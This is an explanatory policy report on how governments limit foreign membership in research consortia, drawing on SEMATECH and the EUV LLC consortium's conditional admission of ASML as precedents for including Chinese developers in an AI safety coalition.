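# National-security limits on foreign membership in research consortia, and what they mean for AI safety cooperation with China

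## How governments decide who may join a research consortium

A research consortium is a group of firms, institutes or states that share the cost and results of research while remaining separate, often rival, bodies. Governments fund many consortia and usually set conditions on who may take part in those they fund. The United States and the European Union have both used such conditions to limit participation by foreign firms, universities and countries, often citing national security. A similar choice now arises in artificial intelligence, over whether to include Chinese developers in a safety coalition, meaning a group of AI developers or governments that shares safety research, tests or incident reports, or agrees on common safeguards. Older consortia show how governments have made such decisions, though governments have meant several different things by both "security" and "foreign".

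### Why rivals pool research

Competing firms often need to solve the same technical problem, and if they work separately, each pays for the whole solution. In *SEMATECH Revisited*, Flamm and Wang (2003) call the wish to avoid this duplicate spending "information sharing" and distinguish it from "coordination", in which firms agree on how much each will spend on research.

Coordination matters because of spillovers, the benefits of one party's research that reach others who did not pay for it. *Research Cooperation and Research Expenditures* notes that knowledge can pass with or without the consent of the firm that produced it. Economists write the share that passes as a coefficient, β, between 0 and 1. Suppose two rivals each spend $100 million and β is 0.3. Each then has $130 million of "effective" research, made up of its own $100 million and 30% of its rival's. When β is high, a firm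 acting alone spends too little because so much of the benefit goes to its competitor, and an agreement on spending raises the total. When β is low, an agreement reduces the total, because much of the private gain from research is business taken from the other firm, and partners who care about their joint profit have no reason to pay for that.

A joint laboratory that shares its results with both firms raises the spillover rate, β, to 1, and the amount of effective research then depends on how the partners set their budgets. In the models that Flamm and Wang review, effective research is highest when partners fix a common budget and lowest when each decides its own contribution, because each can then rely on the other's. Evidence from real consortia is thin. Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found a small drop in research spending among members of SEMATECH, the US chip consortium, and interpreted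 it as savings on duplicate work. Flamm and Wang reply that coordination at low spillovers could produce the same drop. In the model in *Research Joint Ventures* (2022), firms that struggle to raise outside finance have a reason to cooperate even without spillovers, because they can put the money they save on duplicate work into further projects.

Governments subsidise this work partly for the spillovers, which they would like to keep at home but can only partly contain. An unpublished study by John Horrigan, which Flamm and Wang summarise, found some evidence that firms outside SEMATECH gained from its technical announcements. But members learn much more than outsiders, which is the basic case for keeping some rivals out. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department's export-control office, says in its *Deemed Export FAQs*, guidance written before 2013, that nothing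 discloses sensitive know-how more effectively than working side by side in a laboratory.

### Four reasons that share a name

The Council of the European Union's *Council Recommendation of 23 May 2024 on enhancing research security*, which advises member states but does not bind them, combines security and economic concerns. It warns of knowledge reaching foreign militaries, calls "overdependency" on other countries undesirable, asks for "balanced reciprocal openness", and tells governments to avoid protectionism. Stated purposes are therefore a poor guide to why a particular firm is excluded. Better guides are how the rule is designed and what would have to change for the firm to be admitted.

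A rule meant to prevent leaks of knowledge with military use should depend on the subject of the research and the partner's military ties, and it should not restrict what anyone can read in a journal. US export controls, which require permission before listed goods, software or technical knowledge pass to foreigners, largely meet this standard. BIS exempts fundamental research, which it defines as work whose results researchers ordinarily publish and for which they have accepted no secrecy restrictions. The EU text also meets the standard, because it asks institutions to weigh the research field, the partner's links to the military and whether the partner's country pursues civil-military fusion.

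A newer American rule fits this pattern less well. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds basic research, announced that it would stop paying for collaborations with bodies on US restricted-party lists, which include some Chinese universities. *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026) describes this as a move away from case-by-case approval and from balancing risk against benefit. The ban applies to any project with a listed partner, whatever its subject. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed it as a measure against human rights abusers as well as security risks, which adds a justification separate from security. *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that research groups were still pressing the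 agency in December to revise its policies.

When the danger is dependence on a rival's machines, materials or parts, the rule should instead apply to purchases and production sites. It could consistently admit a rival's scientists while refusing its equipment, and it should end once a second supplier exists. The US Defense Department's 2026 rules loosely resemble this. They bar department money from fundamental research that uses equipment from listed entities or is done in collaboration with them, according to *DoD, NSF update policies on restricted entities* (Washburn, 2026). The resemblance is only loose because an equipment ban can also reflect a fear of spying through the equipment.

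The aim of protecting home industry is easier to see in eligibility rules. The best account is *Foreign Eligibility for U.S. Technology Funding* (1995), by the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised Congress. It examined the Advanced Technology Program, a Commerce Department scheme that shared the cost of new technology with industry, and a set of Energy Department programmes under almost identical law. Every applicant, American or not, had to show that its participation served the US economic interest. As evidence, it needed investment and jobs in the United States, and promises to promote manufacture of the resulting products there and to buy parts from "competitive" suppliers. These conditions did not concern weapons, and a foreign firm could meet them by building a laboratory and a factory in the United States.

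Critics told OTA that even a seemingly neutral test of this kind could favour American firms. Multinational firms tend to develop their core technology at home, so American firms would more easily meet a requirement to do substantial research in the United States. The requirement would have affected Japanese companies most, because their US investments included less research than those of the major European investors.

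One sign that a government is bargaining for reciprocal access is a condition that only another government can meet. Under the same US laws, a foreign-owned applicant's home country had to give American firms comparable access to its research programmes, comparable freedom to invest, and adequate protection of intellectual property. The congressional staff who drafted the rule told OTA that they had considered and rejected strict reciprocity, and that the rule was not meant to retaliate against other countries or change their programmes. Whatever the intent, the effect on applicants was the same. OTA doubted that the rule would change much abroad, at least where the foreign practice at issue was unrelated to research funding.

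Officials also had considerable discretion in applying it. By 1995 the Commerce Department had made 15 findings on companies from seven countries and had ruled out only those from Japan, which it found had failed all three criteria. It used its judgement to pass France, although France restricted foreign investment in important respects. The Energy Department, applying nearly the same wording, had reviewed more than 50 companies, very few of them foreign-owned, and had found none ineligible. State Department officials negotiating with Japan learned of the Commerce decision only after it was made.

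### Who counts as foreign

Governments use four tests to decide whether an organisation is foreign: where it is registered, who owns or controls it, where it does its work, and which nationality its staff hold. These tests can give very different results for the same firm. Tarnbrook Photonics, an invented example, is registered in Delaware and has a laboratory and a small production line in Oregon. A company based in Shenzhen owns 70 per cent of it. Its engineers include a Chinese citizen on a US work visa, a Chinese citizen with a US green card, and a woman born in China who has since become Canadian.

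Tarnbrook is registered in the United States, which was enough to meet the Advanced Technology Program's first eligibility requirement. According to NIST, which ran the program, foreign-owned companies located abroad could not apply, but their US subsidiaries could if they met extra conditions.

Tarnbrook is Chinese under an ownership and control test, which treats an entity as foreign because of who owns or directs it, wherever it is registered. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), BIS began in November 2026 to require licences for the advanced chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. Tarnbrook would count as such a company despite its Oregon address, assuming its Shenzhen owner has no parent of its own. It could face further restrictions if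 that owner were on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign bodies to which controlled items may not be supplied without a licence. A 2025 rule extends those controls to affiliates of listed bodies, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends it until 10 January 2027. The EU recommendation is milder, advising a risk appraisal for partners established in the Union but owned or controlled from outside it.

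Tarnbrook passes a test based on where a company does its work. The US Defense Department's Technology Reinvestment Program, a 1990s scheme that OTA also describes, required firms to carry out a significant part of their research, engineering and manufacturing in the United States. An American-owned company that did all of this work in Singapore would have failed. The programme also applied an ownership test, so Tarnbrook's eligibility would still have depended on how China treated American firms.

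Export rules treat staff in the firm's own laboratory differently depending on their nationality. Under US rules on "deemed exports", showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The rules don't cover the engineer with the green card. BIS guidance goes by a person's most recent citizenship or permanent residence, so showing the technology to the Canadian counts as exporting it to Canada. Showing it to her colleague on the work visa requires a licence whenever sending it to China would. Some agencies go further and restrict people by nationality alone. In 2025 NASA restricted Chinese nationals' access to its facilities, materials and network, even if they had valid visas, according to AFP's *NASA blocks Chinese citizens from working on space programs* (2025).

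Statutes often combine these tests. *42 USC 16375*, a US law on eligibility for certain awards published by OpenJurist, requires registration in the United States and either American ownership or a parent company from a country that treats American firms comparably. Tarnbrook meets the registration requirement but fails the ownership requirement because of its parent company. It would still fail if it hired only Americans and doubled its Oregon payroll.

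### Where a limit can apply

Refusing membership is the most visible way to restrict a firm's participation. Members help choose the projects and see the work as it happens, so refusing a firm membership excludes it from both decisions and knowledge. But a government can also leave membership open and restrict participation in other ways.

A government can withhold money. Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, has a status for participants that do work but receive no EU funds. Funding conditions can also apply far beyond the funded project. Under the NSF policy due to take effect in fiscal year 2027, senior researchers on a grant may not hold a position with a listed body or take research support from one while the grant runs, according to Ohio State University's summary for its staff. A funding condition can have the same effect as a membership rule. In the autumn of 2026 the Pentagon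 ordered 30 universities to review their foreign ties or risk losing federal funding, and *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order* (Peck, 2026) reports that institutions cut ties in response.

A consortium can also give members early access to results or cheaper licences, or restrict where they use what they learn, as the Advanced Technology Program did by having them promise to manufacture in the United States. These limits last only until the consortium publishes its results, because outsiders then have them too.

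Finally, governments can restrict the movement of people and technical data, so a foreign firm may be a full member of a consortium even though its engineers cannot enter a laboratory or open a file. How often this matters depends on the subject. Stony Brook University's *Deemed Exports* states that most university work involves no deemed export, because the information is uncontrolled or excluded. A bill before the U.S. Congress in 2026 defined research collaboration more broadly, to include personnel exchanges, visiting appointments and joint supervision of students.

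### Barred, uninvited or unwilling

A foreign firm can be left out of a consortium without a formal decision to exclude it. The Commerce Department barred Japanese-owned companies from the Advanced Technology Program through a formal finding against Japan, with reasons that a company or its government could dispute. By contrast, OTA records only that Toyota and Daimler had "not been encouraged" to take part in the Program for a New Generation of Vehicles, a partnership between the US government and the three big American carmakers. This informal exclusion is easier to impose and harder to trace, because an uninvited firm has no ruling to appeal against and the organisers need not give a reason. It is also easier to reverse, since nobody has to amend a law.

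Other firms stay away by choice. A firm that shares its results gives up the chance to pull ahead alone, and *Research Joint Ventures* finds that under intense competition this chance is worth more than the gain from innovating together. A leading firm may therefore decline an invitation that a lagging firm would accept. Even founding members can leave, as three of SEMATECH's did in 1992.

The categories are harder to tell apart when a government makes participation costly. The universities that cut foreign ties after the Pentagon's order chose to do so, but they did it to keep their funding, and their former partners had no say. A membership list is not enough to distinguish these situations, which also requires the eligibility rule and some record of whether an absent firm was invited or applied.

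## The US chip consortium SEMATECH and its exclusion of foreign firms

SEMATECH, short for "semiconductor manufacturing technology", was a consortium that US chipmakers founded in 1987 to catch up with Japan in chip manufacturing. The Defense Department paid about half its costs until the mid-1990s, and for most of that period no foreign-owned firm could join. SEMATECH continued after both the subsidy and the ban ended, so its history shows what happened to a security-based membership limit once the original danger had receded.

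### How lost sales became a security problem

In 1975 US companies sold nearly 60 per cent of the world's merchant chips, which manufacturers sell to other firms rather than build into their own products. By 1986 their estimated share had fallen below 45 per cent, while Japan's had risen from 20 per cent to slightly over 45. The US share fell most in dynamic random access memory (DRAM), the standard memory chip in computers, from almost 100 per cent to less than 5. These figures come from the Defense Science Board's *Defense Semiconductor Dependency* (1987), in which a task force of Pentagon advisers, chaired by Norman Augustine, assessed what the decline meant for US weapons.

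The task force reasoned that US forces relied on better weapons to offset their adversaries' greater numbers, that those weapons depended on electronics, and that electronics depended on chips. To lead in chips, US firms had to make them in large volumes, and only commercial customers bought enough to support that. If US firms lost the commercial market, they would lose the technology too, and the Pentagon would have to get its most advanced chips from abroad, which the task force called "an unacceptable situation". The Pentagon could not save the industry with its own orders, because it bought less than 10 per cent of the world's chips by value and about 3 per cent by number.

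This argument was mainly about dependence. The task force accepted foreign chips as long as American suppliers could replace them in time if deliveries stopped. It also worried that the Soviet Union could obtain the technology more easily in other countries, but it did not present Japan as a military threat. Augustine wrote that blaming the decline on foreign misconduct would be a "gross oversimplification". Japanese chipmakers had invested about 35 per cent of sales in plant and equipment, against about 20 per cent at US merchant firms. Stockpiles, which the task force also mentioned, could have covered a wartime interruption, but they would not have kept US weapons ahead because a new generation of chips appeared every two or three years.

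The task force proposed an institute to develop manufacturing methods. Industry would provide about $250 million in starting capital, and the Pentagon would provide about $200 million a year for five years. Only firms with "beneficial ownership" in the United States could join. The task force's summary listed this restriction last among nine design features and gave no reason for it.

According to GAO's *The SEMATECH Consortium's Start-up Activities* (1989), an audit for Congress, the Semiconductor Industry Association had already set up a planning group in September 1986, and SEMATECH was incorporated in August 1987. Its 14 members included Intel, IBM, Texas Instruments and Motorola. In December 1987 Congress authorised the Defense Department to take part and provided $100 million for each of the first two fiscal years, half of what the task force had wanted from the Pentagon. The members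 had to supply at least half of an annual budget of about $200 million and give two years' notice before leaving.

According to Irwin and Klenow (1996), in *High-tech R&D subsidies*, each member paid 1 per cent of its chip sales towards the members' half of the funding, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. The cap favoured large firms, since a company with sales of $3 billion paid only half a per cent. SEMATECH's rules excluded foreign firms, but some smaller American chipmakers said they could not join either, because they could not afford the dues or spare their best engineers for a year or more at its factory in Austin, Texas.

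### American ownership as the test

*SEMATECH Progress and Prospects* (Mayer 1989), the federal Advisory Council's report on the consortium's first year, sets out the membership rule. Members had to be based in the United States, and Americans had to own and operate most of the company. A Japanese firm therefore could not qualify by building a factory in the United States. An ownership requirement also applied to overseas plants, where members could use SEMATECH's results if the plant was at least 51 per cent US-owned.

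Flamm and Wang record that SEMATECH applied this rule in 1988 to NEC, one of Japan's largest chipmakers, which wanted to join and had a US production plant. Tech Monitor, citing the *New York Times*, reported that NEC had offered to bring some of its own process technology. Robert Noyce, SEMATECH's chief executive, replied that the consortium existed for the benefit of the American taxpayer and American industry. Irwin and Klenow instead say that SEMATECH refused Hitachi's US subsidiary that year. They may have confused the two firms, or both may have applied, but the news report from the time supports the NEC account.

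Critics of the refusal pointed out that SEMATECH worked mainly on manufacturing processes, in which Japan was ahead. The Defense Science Board had compared 25 chip products and processes and found Japan leading in 12, the United States in 5 and neither in the other 8. Refusing NEC therefore protected SEMATECH's knowledge but also meant giving up access to NEC's. The critics added that IBM and Texas Instruments made their latest chips in Japan with Japanese staff, while most Japanese firms did the equivalent in the United States, so a firm's nationality was a poor guide to where it made its chips.

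The security argument only weakly supported the refusal. A foreign parent could close its American plant or keep its newest process at home, so NEC's factory would not have guaranteed the Pentagon a supply of the best chips. But a government worried only about that risk could have asked NEC to commit to developing and making its newest chips in the United States, much as the Advanced Technology Program later asked of foreign applicants. Noyce's reply was about who should benefit from public money, which is an argument for protecting domestic industry. Mayer likewise describes SEMATECH's own purposes as primarily commercial and its help to the military as a result of having a strong domestic industry.

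Excluding foreign firms would have achieved little if they had obtained SEMATECH's results anyway, and Mayer lists the precautions the consortium took. It gave proprietary information only to employees with a "need to know", encrypted its online data and had outside advisers sign non-disclosure statements. Its headquarters had a poster that read "Loose Lips Sink Chips". SEMATECH intended to buy all its equipment from US suppliers, and the suppliers' association, SEMI/SEMATECH, admitted only US-owned firms. Suppliers could sell elsewhere, but they had to offer new equipment to SEMATECH and its members first.

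These rules were meant to give members a head start. SEMATECH aimed to be six to twelve months ahead of the leading foreign chipmakers by 1993, and even a six-month lead was substantial in this industry. Irwin and Klenow report that equipment makers at first could not sell machines developed with SEMATECH's help to non-members for a year, and that members had exclusive use of the consortium's knowledge for two years. After that, other US firms could license it cheaply. Non-members and equipment makers attacked the one-year sales ban, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991, but members kept an option to buy new machines six to nine months before anyone else. The original rules had delayed American outsiders as well as Japanese ones, which helps explain why SEMATECH's defenders found it hard to argue that the rules served the national interest.

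Members' own business deals left a much larger gap in the exclusion of foreign firms. At least five members had joint development, manufacturing or marketing arrangements with Japanese firms. Motorola had agreed to exchange its most advanced chip technology with Toshiba over five years in return for help entering the Japanese market. Texas Instruments and Hitachi were developing a memory chip together. SEMATECH did not restrict such ventures. Mayer thought the danger of leaks "should not be exaggerated", because firms could probably cooperate with foreign firms in some parts of the business and compete with them in others, as SEMATECH's members already did with each other.

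That is a reasonable defence of the alliances, but it also weakens the case for excluding NEC. If Motorola's engineers could separate what they shared with Toshiba from what they withheld, they could presumably have done the same with NEC's engineers at SEMATECH. But in a private alliance Motorola risked its own secrets and negotiated something in return, whereas a leak from the consortium would also have harmed the other members and the taxpayer.

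### From American to international membership

SEMATECH opened to foreign firms in stages. In 1995 it decided to work with foreign companies on equipment for 300 mm silicon wafers, which hold more chips than the 200 mm wafers then in use. Federal funding ended by mutual agreement in fiscal 1996. Two studies, *Government as Network Catalyst* (2019) and *Between Promise and Performance* (2019), also date the end of the ban on foreign firms to 1996. Flamm and Wang describe a slower change, in which foreign firms first joined a single project and the parent consortium stayed American for several more years.

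In April 1998 the 300 mm project became a division of a new subsidiary, International SEMATECH. The trade magazine Semiconductor Digest reported that Hyundai of South Korea, TSMC of Taiwan and three European firms, Philips, Siemens and SGS-Thomson, had agreed to join. Samsung and LG Semicon, which had belonged to the 300 mm project, declined and gave up their memberships. SEMATECH did not invite any Japanese company. In 1999 the original consortium reorganised itself into International SEMATECH, which soon had eight American and five foreign members.

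The end of the federal subsidy helps explain when SEMATECH opened to foreign firms. Noyce had defended the ban on behalf of taxpayers, an argument that lost its force once federal funding stopped. SEMATECH announced in mid-1994 that it would give up federal money, and decided a year later to work with foreign firms. But the end of the subsidy cannot explain which foreign firms it admitted. In 1998, more than a year after the last federal contribution, SEMATECH admitted Korean, Taiwanese and European companies but still excluded Japanese ones.

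Cost better explains why SEMATECH wanted foreign partners at all. Moving to a larger wafer meant developing new machines for every stage of production, and more participants could share the expense. Mark Melliar-Smith, then SEMATECH's president, called international expansion "the most cost-effective way" forward. But if cost had been the only consideration, SEMATECH would have had reason to invite Japan's chipmakers, which were among the largest in the world and could have paid a good part of the bill.

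The recovery of the US industry probably made its firms less afraid of sharing with partners from Europe, Korea and Taiwan. By the mid-1990s they had regained much of the ground they had lost, for reasons that went well beyond SEMATECH. Irwin and Klenow point to a weaker dollar, a trade agreement that reduced Japanese competition and the growing importance of microprocessors compared with memory chips. The omission of Japanese firms, however, suggests that the recovery had not removed the fear of Japan.

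The pattern of invitations suggests that SEMATECH had been guarding against Japanese firms more than against foreign ownership in general. Its original by-laws excluded Dutch and Japanese companies alike. Once SEMATECH could choose its partners without federal money, it dropped the general ban but still did not invite Japanese firms. Another possible explanation is that Japanese firms had research consortia of their own.

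Japan and the United States had been copying each other's consortia for two decades. Japan's joint projects on very large-scale integrated circuits (VLSI) in the late 1970s partly inspired SEMATECH. According to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *SEMATECH semiconductor manufacturing equipment development*, US lawmakers also had these projects in mind in 1984 when they relaxed the antitrust rules that discouraged joint research. In 1989 Mayer warned that foreign programmes might cancel out SEMATECH's benefits. One was SORTEC, in which 13 Japanese companies worked on X-ray lithography, a way of printing finer circuits, with $100 million in initial government support. SORTEC dated from 1986 and predated SEMATECH. Japanese industry responded to SEMATECH in the mid-1990s by forming a new generation of chip consortia. Flamm and Wang say that the SEMATECH model greatly influenced them.

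Flamm and Wang credit this to the American model's apparent success, not to resentment at the ban, and Japan had organised such projects before SEMATECH existed, so the refusal of NEC can't be said to have caused it. But the ban meant that Japanese firms that wanted what SEMATECH offered had to organise it at home, and the two sides then probably paid for some of the same research.

Japanese firms eventually entered SEMATECH through a subsidiary. In July 2006, 18 years after the refusal, NEC's chip company joined the International SEMATECH Manufacturing Initiative, which helped members raise factory productivity and cut the cost of each wafer (Semiconductor Digest, 2006). Panasonic and Renesas, another Japanese chipmaker, also joined. Comparing factory performance had been one of SEMATECH's most useful activities from its early years, and it required members to reveal results rather than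 designs.

### What the research-spending studies found

SEMATECH's members generally thought it was worth the money. Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, estimated that membership had saved it $200 million to $300 million through better yields and more efficient production. Such company estimates are hard to check, so economists have looked at what members spent on research.

Irwin and Klenow used financial records from 1970 to 1993 for 71 US firms whose main business was semiconductors. Only six of SEMATECH's 14 members were among them. These six raised their average research spending from 10.5 per cent of sales before 1988 to 11.4 per cent afterwards, while the average for non-members rose much more, from 7.4 to 11.3 per cent. After adjusting for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending in the previous year, its age and conditions across the industry, Irwin and Klenow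 concluded that members spent less on research than they would have without joining, by roughly 1.4 per cent of sales, or about $300 million a year.

Irwin and Klenow argued that savings on duplicate work do not justify a subsidy, since firms already have an incentive to pursue those savings. Besides their point about coordination, Flamm and Wang object that sharing work can also lead firms to spend more. In an example with invented figures, two companies each need $60 million of basic process research and another $40 million to develop their own product, which would earn $90 million. Neither would go ahead alone, because it would spend $100 million to earn $90 million. If they split the basic research, each pays $70 million and both proceed, which raises total research spending from nothing to $140 million. A fall in spending therefore does not show that SEMATECH only helped firms share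 research, and a rise would not have ruled sharing out.

More damagingly, Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data and could not reproduce many of the published results. Irwin and Klenow had swapped the figures for research as a share of sales with those for research as a share of assets in their table. One estimate for the full period, printed as a drop of 1.04 percentage points, should have been about a hundredth of a point. The corresponding estimate weighted by firms' assets was still a drop of 1.53 points. The comparison group was also poor, because all six members made a broad range of integrated circuits, whereas 12 of the 71 firms were not directly involved in making semiconductors.

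Flamm and Wang then removed the unsuitable firms, added new ones and extended the records to 1998. For the original years alone, their weighted estimates showed a long-run reduction in members' research spending of about 2 per cent of sales. With the longer records, the estimates rose to between 4 and 9 per cent, but they were much less precise and varied with the choice of firms and method. Flamm and Wang cautiously concluded that SEMATECH had reduced its members' research spending somewhat, and that the statistical model did not fit the industry well. They gave more weight to the fact that members kept paying after the subsidy ended, and paid more than their earlier private contributions.

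Neither study isolates the effect of excluding foreign firms. Both compare members with non-members among companies that were almost all American, and the ban was in force for most of the SEMATECH years in the data. Estimating the ban's effect would require a similar consortium that admitted foreign firms, or detailed records of what firms learned before and after the rule changed.

Flamm and Wang found that the spending gap between SEMATECH's American members and other chip firms widened sharply in 1998, when the international members arrived. They suggest that the newcomers' resources may have allowed the American members to hold back their spending while the rest of the industry raised its own. They also suggest that members were benefiting from SEMATECH's earlier investments. One unusual year is not enough evidence to tell which explanation is right.

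### The failed rescue of GCA

The policy of relying on American suppliers had a clearer result. GCA made steppers, the machines that project circuit patterns onto a wafer. According to Mayer, it sold 175 of the 240 steppers bought worldwide in 1981, while Nikon of Japan sold 15. By 1985 Nikon was outselling GCA by 145 to 115, apparently because its machines and service were better. SEMATECH put $75 million into GCA, but the company still closed, according to *Implementing the CHIPS Act*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. CSIS calls this perhaps the consortium's biggest failure, and part of a wider failure to build a supply chain from domestic firms alone.

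Changes in ownership made that goal harder to reach. In 1988 SEMATECH looked for an American buyer for Monsanto's silicon wafer business, the last large US-owned merchant producer of wafers. It found none, and the West German company Huels agreed to buy the business. Under the consortium's definition, the sale meant the supplier was no longer American, even if its factories and staff stayed where they were. *A Report to Congress*, by the Advisory Council on Federal Participation in SEMATECH, describes several consortium members returning to the memory market or expanding in it in 1989, while their US-owned suppliers continued to decline.

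GCA's closure is weak evidence about the membership rule, because SEMATECH could have admitted NEC and still backed an American toolmaker. GCA had also lost its lead before SEMATECH existed, and its chief executive admitted it had been late with a reliable machine for the next generation of chips. The case is stronger evidence about the aim behind the rule, because SEMATECH could reserve its research for American firms but did not make an American stepper competitive with Nikon's, even with $75 million. CSIS argues that Congress learned from this when it wrote the CHIPS Act of 2022, which created the National Semiconductor Technology Center and allowed US companies to collaborate with trusted partners abroad, notably in Europe and Japan.

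## The EUV lithography consortium and the conditional admission of ASML

SEMATECH's US-only rule did not rescue the American makers of steppers, the standard lithography machines. In the late 1990s two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, had 50 and 29 per cent of the world market. ASM Lithography (ASML), a Dutch company, had 10 per cent, and American companies together had less than 10. These figures come from *Cooperative Research and Development Agreements and Semiconductor Technology* (Schacht and McLoughlin, 1998), a report to Congress on EUV LLC, then a new consortium of US chipmakers. Unlike SEMATECH, EUV LLC wanted foreign firms to take part, and the US government had to decide which ones to allow. The government blocked the Japanese toolmakers and admitted ASML on conditions.

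### Research from the weapons laboratories

Lithography exposes light-sensitive chemicals on the wafer, and shorter wavelengths of light can print finer details. The best earlier machines use deep ultraviolet light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres (billionths of a metre), while extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Because air and glass absorb EUV light, it has to travel through a vacuum, guided by almost flawless mirrors instead of lenses. The machine produces the light by firing lasers at 50,000 droplets of tin every second.

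*Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* (VerWey 2024) attributes much of the early work to the US Energy Department's national laboratories, which had experience with lasers and precision optics from weapons and fusion research. In 1988 members of the laser fusion programme at Lawrence Livermore proposed a lithography system using EUV light, then called soft X-rays. Sandia, another weapons laboratory, demonstrated one with AT&T Bell Labs in the early 1990s. Lawrence Berkeley had a very bright source of EUV light for testing mirrors.

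Some of the knowledge behind EUV lithography came from outside the United States. Hiroo Kinoshita of NTT, the Japanese telephone company, presented images made with soft X-rays in 1986, and the Livermore team built on his research. Kinoshita later listed about 300 people who had made important contributions by 1996, of whom about 225 worked in the United States, 45 in Japan and 30 in Europe. Keeping Nikon out of the laboratories could therefore deny it the largest body of expertise, but not the basic idea.

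### Who paid and who held the rights

The Energy Department stopped funding its EUV programme in the mid-1990s as part of wider budget cuts. Intel paid to keep the research teams together and in 1997 formed EUV LLC with Motorola and AMD. Intel's transcript of the launch, *Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography Conference Call* (1997), records Energy Secretary Federico Peña saying that the companies would contribute $250 million over three years. Of this, $130 million would cover the laboratories' expenses and $120 million would be materials, equipment and staff. Semiconductor Digest's *Industry funds DOE lithography development* (1997) reported that other US companies could join for at least $5 million. Peña stressed that industry was paying the entire cost, which was true of the new work, though taxpayers had paid for the research it built on.

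In return, the consortium received exclusive rights to use the resulting inventions for EUV lithography. Rights to other uses went back to the laboratories, and the government kept a free licence for defence purposes. EUV LLC would license the technology to toolmakers, who would build the machines. According to *Foreign Participation in US-Funded R&D* (Borrus, 1998), a draft paper from the University of California, Berkeley, the chipmakers would then get discounts on those machines and royalties on their sale. The chipmakers were the consortium's members and the toolmakers were its licensees, and the main dispute was over which toolmakers could have a licence.

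The government had a say because EUV LLC worked with the laboratories under a cooperative research and development agreement, a type of contract Congress had created to move federal technology into industry. Laboratory directors had to favour businesses that would manufacture the resulting products substantially in the United States. If a foreign company or government controlled the applicant, the directors also had to consider whether that foreign country offered Americans similar agreements. Energy Department headquarters had to approve the contract, and US export controls applied to the results. The EUV agreement also contained a "net U.S. benefit" clause, which VerWey describes as essentially a commitment to use the results to support US manufacturing.

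### The dispute over Nikon and ASML

Intel had expected Nikon to take part. Its launch press release, *Government-Industry Partnership To Develop Advanced Lithography Technology* (1997), listed both Nikon and ASML among the project's supporters. On the launch call, Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore said that the firms supplying more than 75 per cent of lithography equipment would probably participate, a share that was impossible to reach without Nikon at the time.

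A reporter for *Nature* opened the questions on the call by asking how the government would stop the project from perpetuating Japanese dominance. Peña replied that any foreign company involved would have to manufacture in the United States for the first two years. Four senior House Democrats were not satisfied and sent Peña 23 questions in October 1997. AIP's *Congressional Challenge to DOE/Intel CRADA; DOE Hearing* (1997) reports that they objected to both Nikon and ASML. They warned of "serious and unprecedented access to U.S. national defense labs by foreign companies" and feared that the licensing terms left American firms unprotected.

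The security objection applied equally to ASML and Nikon, unless officials trusted a Dutch firm more with what it saw in the laboratories. The commercial objection applied more strongly to Nikon, which already had half the market and could use the technology to drive its American competitors out of business. Officials also mixed the two objections. At a 1997 Commerce Department forum on a possible all-American lithography consortium, William Reinsch, the department's head of export controls, spoke of both national security and a chance to "regain leadership in international markets".

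Supporters of the original plan told Congress that the chipmakers were paying for the research and should be free to choose the best suppliers. They thought the manufacturing requirement and export controls provided enough protection. Schacht and McLoughlin added that Nikon and Canon led in existing machines but not in EUV. This weakened the argument that they were needed, but it also meant they had more to gain from a licence.

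Borrus argued for admitting ASML in particular. The obvious American licensee was Silicon Valley Group (SVG), which led in the most advanced machines but had less than 5 per cent of the market. US chipmakers refused to depend on a single supplier, even an American one. Nikon and Canon already dominated the market, and licensing either as the second supplier would strengthen their position, while licensing ASML would weaken it. ASML also knew how to process wafers quickly in volume, and it came from an allied country whose market was open to American firms. Borrus acknowledged that ASML might keep SVG from becoming dominant, but expected the two together to have a better chance of setting a world standard.

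The government eventually decided much as Borrus had recommended. It effectively blocked the Japanese toolmakers, approved ASML in February 1999 and allowed it to sign a contract with EUV LLC that June. VerWey counts ASML as a member, but Sandia National Laboratories' 2001 list of the companies in the consortium, in *Partners Unveil First Extreme Ultraviolet Chip-making Machine*, included only chipmakers. One was a foreign company, Germany's Infineon, which had negotiated its way in by offering $10 million, over the Commerce Department's objections. Linden, Mowery and Ziedonis (2000), in *National Technology Policy in Global Markets*, judged the project better designed than earlier agreements of its kind but thought it illustrated how hard it is to balance political and economic goals.

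### What ASML promised and what it did

According to VerWey, ASML committed to build a US factory comparable in scale to its Dutch one, buy 55 per cent of the components of its commercial EUV machines from US suppliers, and share technology from EUCLIDES, the European EUV programme it led. Ernest Moniz, then under secretary of energy, said ASML would build the factory if EUV proved viable, according to a 1999 EE Times report quoted by a commenter in the online discussion *Dutch Align with US Export Controls on Some ASML Chip Tools* (2025). The factory would then supply all of ASML's US sales, and ASML would also set up an American research centre.

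EUV proved viable, but ASML assembles its EUV machines in the Netherlands and ships them to American customers from there. It has substantial US operations, mostly because it bought American companies that already had them. It is unclear whether the Energy Department released ASML from the factory promise, accepted the acquisitions as a substitute, or never enforced it.

The promise about components also looks doubtful. *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020), which summarises a Reuters investigation, reports a Commerce Department audit that found US-made parts accounted for less than 25 per cent of an EUV machine's value. The two percentages may not measure the same thing, since a machine could contain many cheap American parts and a few very expensive German ones. Two German companies, Zeiss and TRUMPF, supply the mirrors and lasers respectively. Even so,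 the gap is large enough to suggest that nobody held ASML to the 55 per cent.

ASML probably did more to keep its promise on sharing research than its promises on manufacturing and suppliers. The contract closely aligned EUCLIDES with the American work, and the three regional programmes exchanged results at annual workshops from 1999. This was the easiest promise to keep, because ASML needed the collaboration, whereas moving its factory and replacing its suppliers would have been expensive. The Energy Department had the most power to insist on those changes before ASML had the technology, but ASML did not have to make them until it had commercial machines to sell. EUV LLC closed in 2004, nine years before ASML shipped its first production system.

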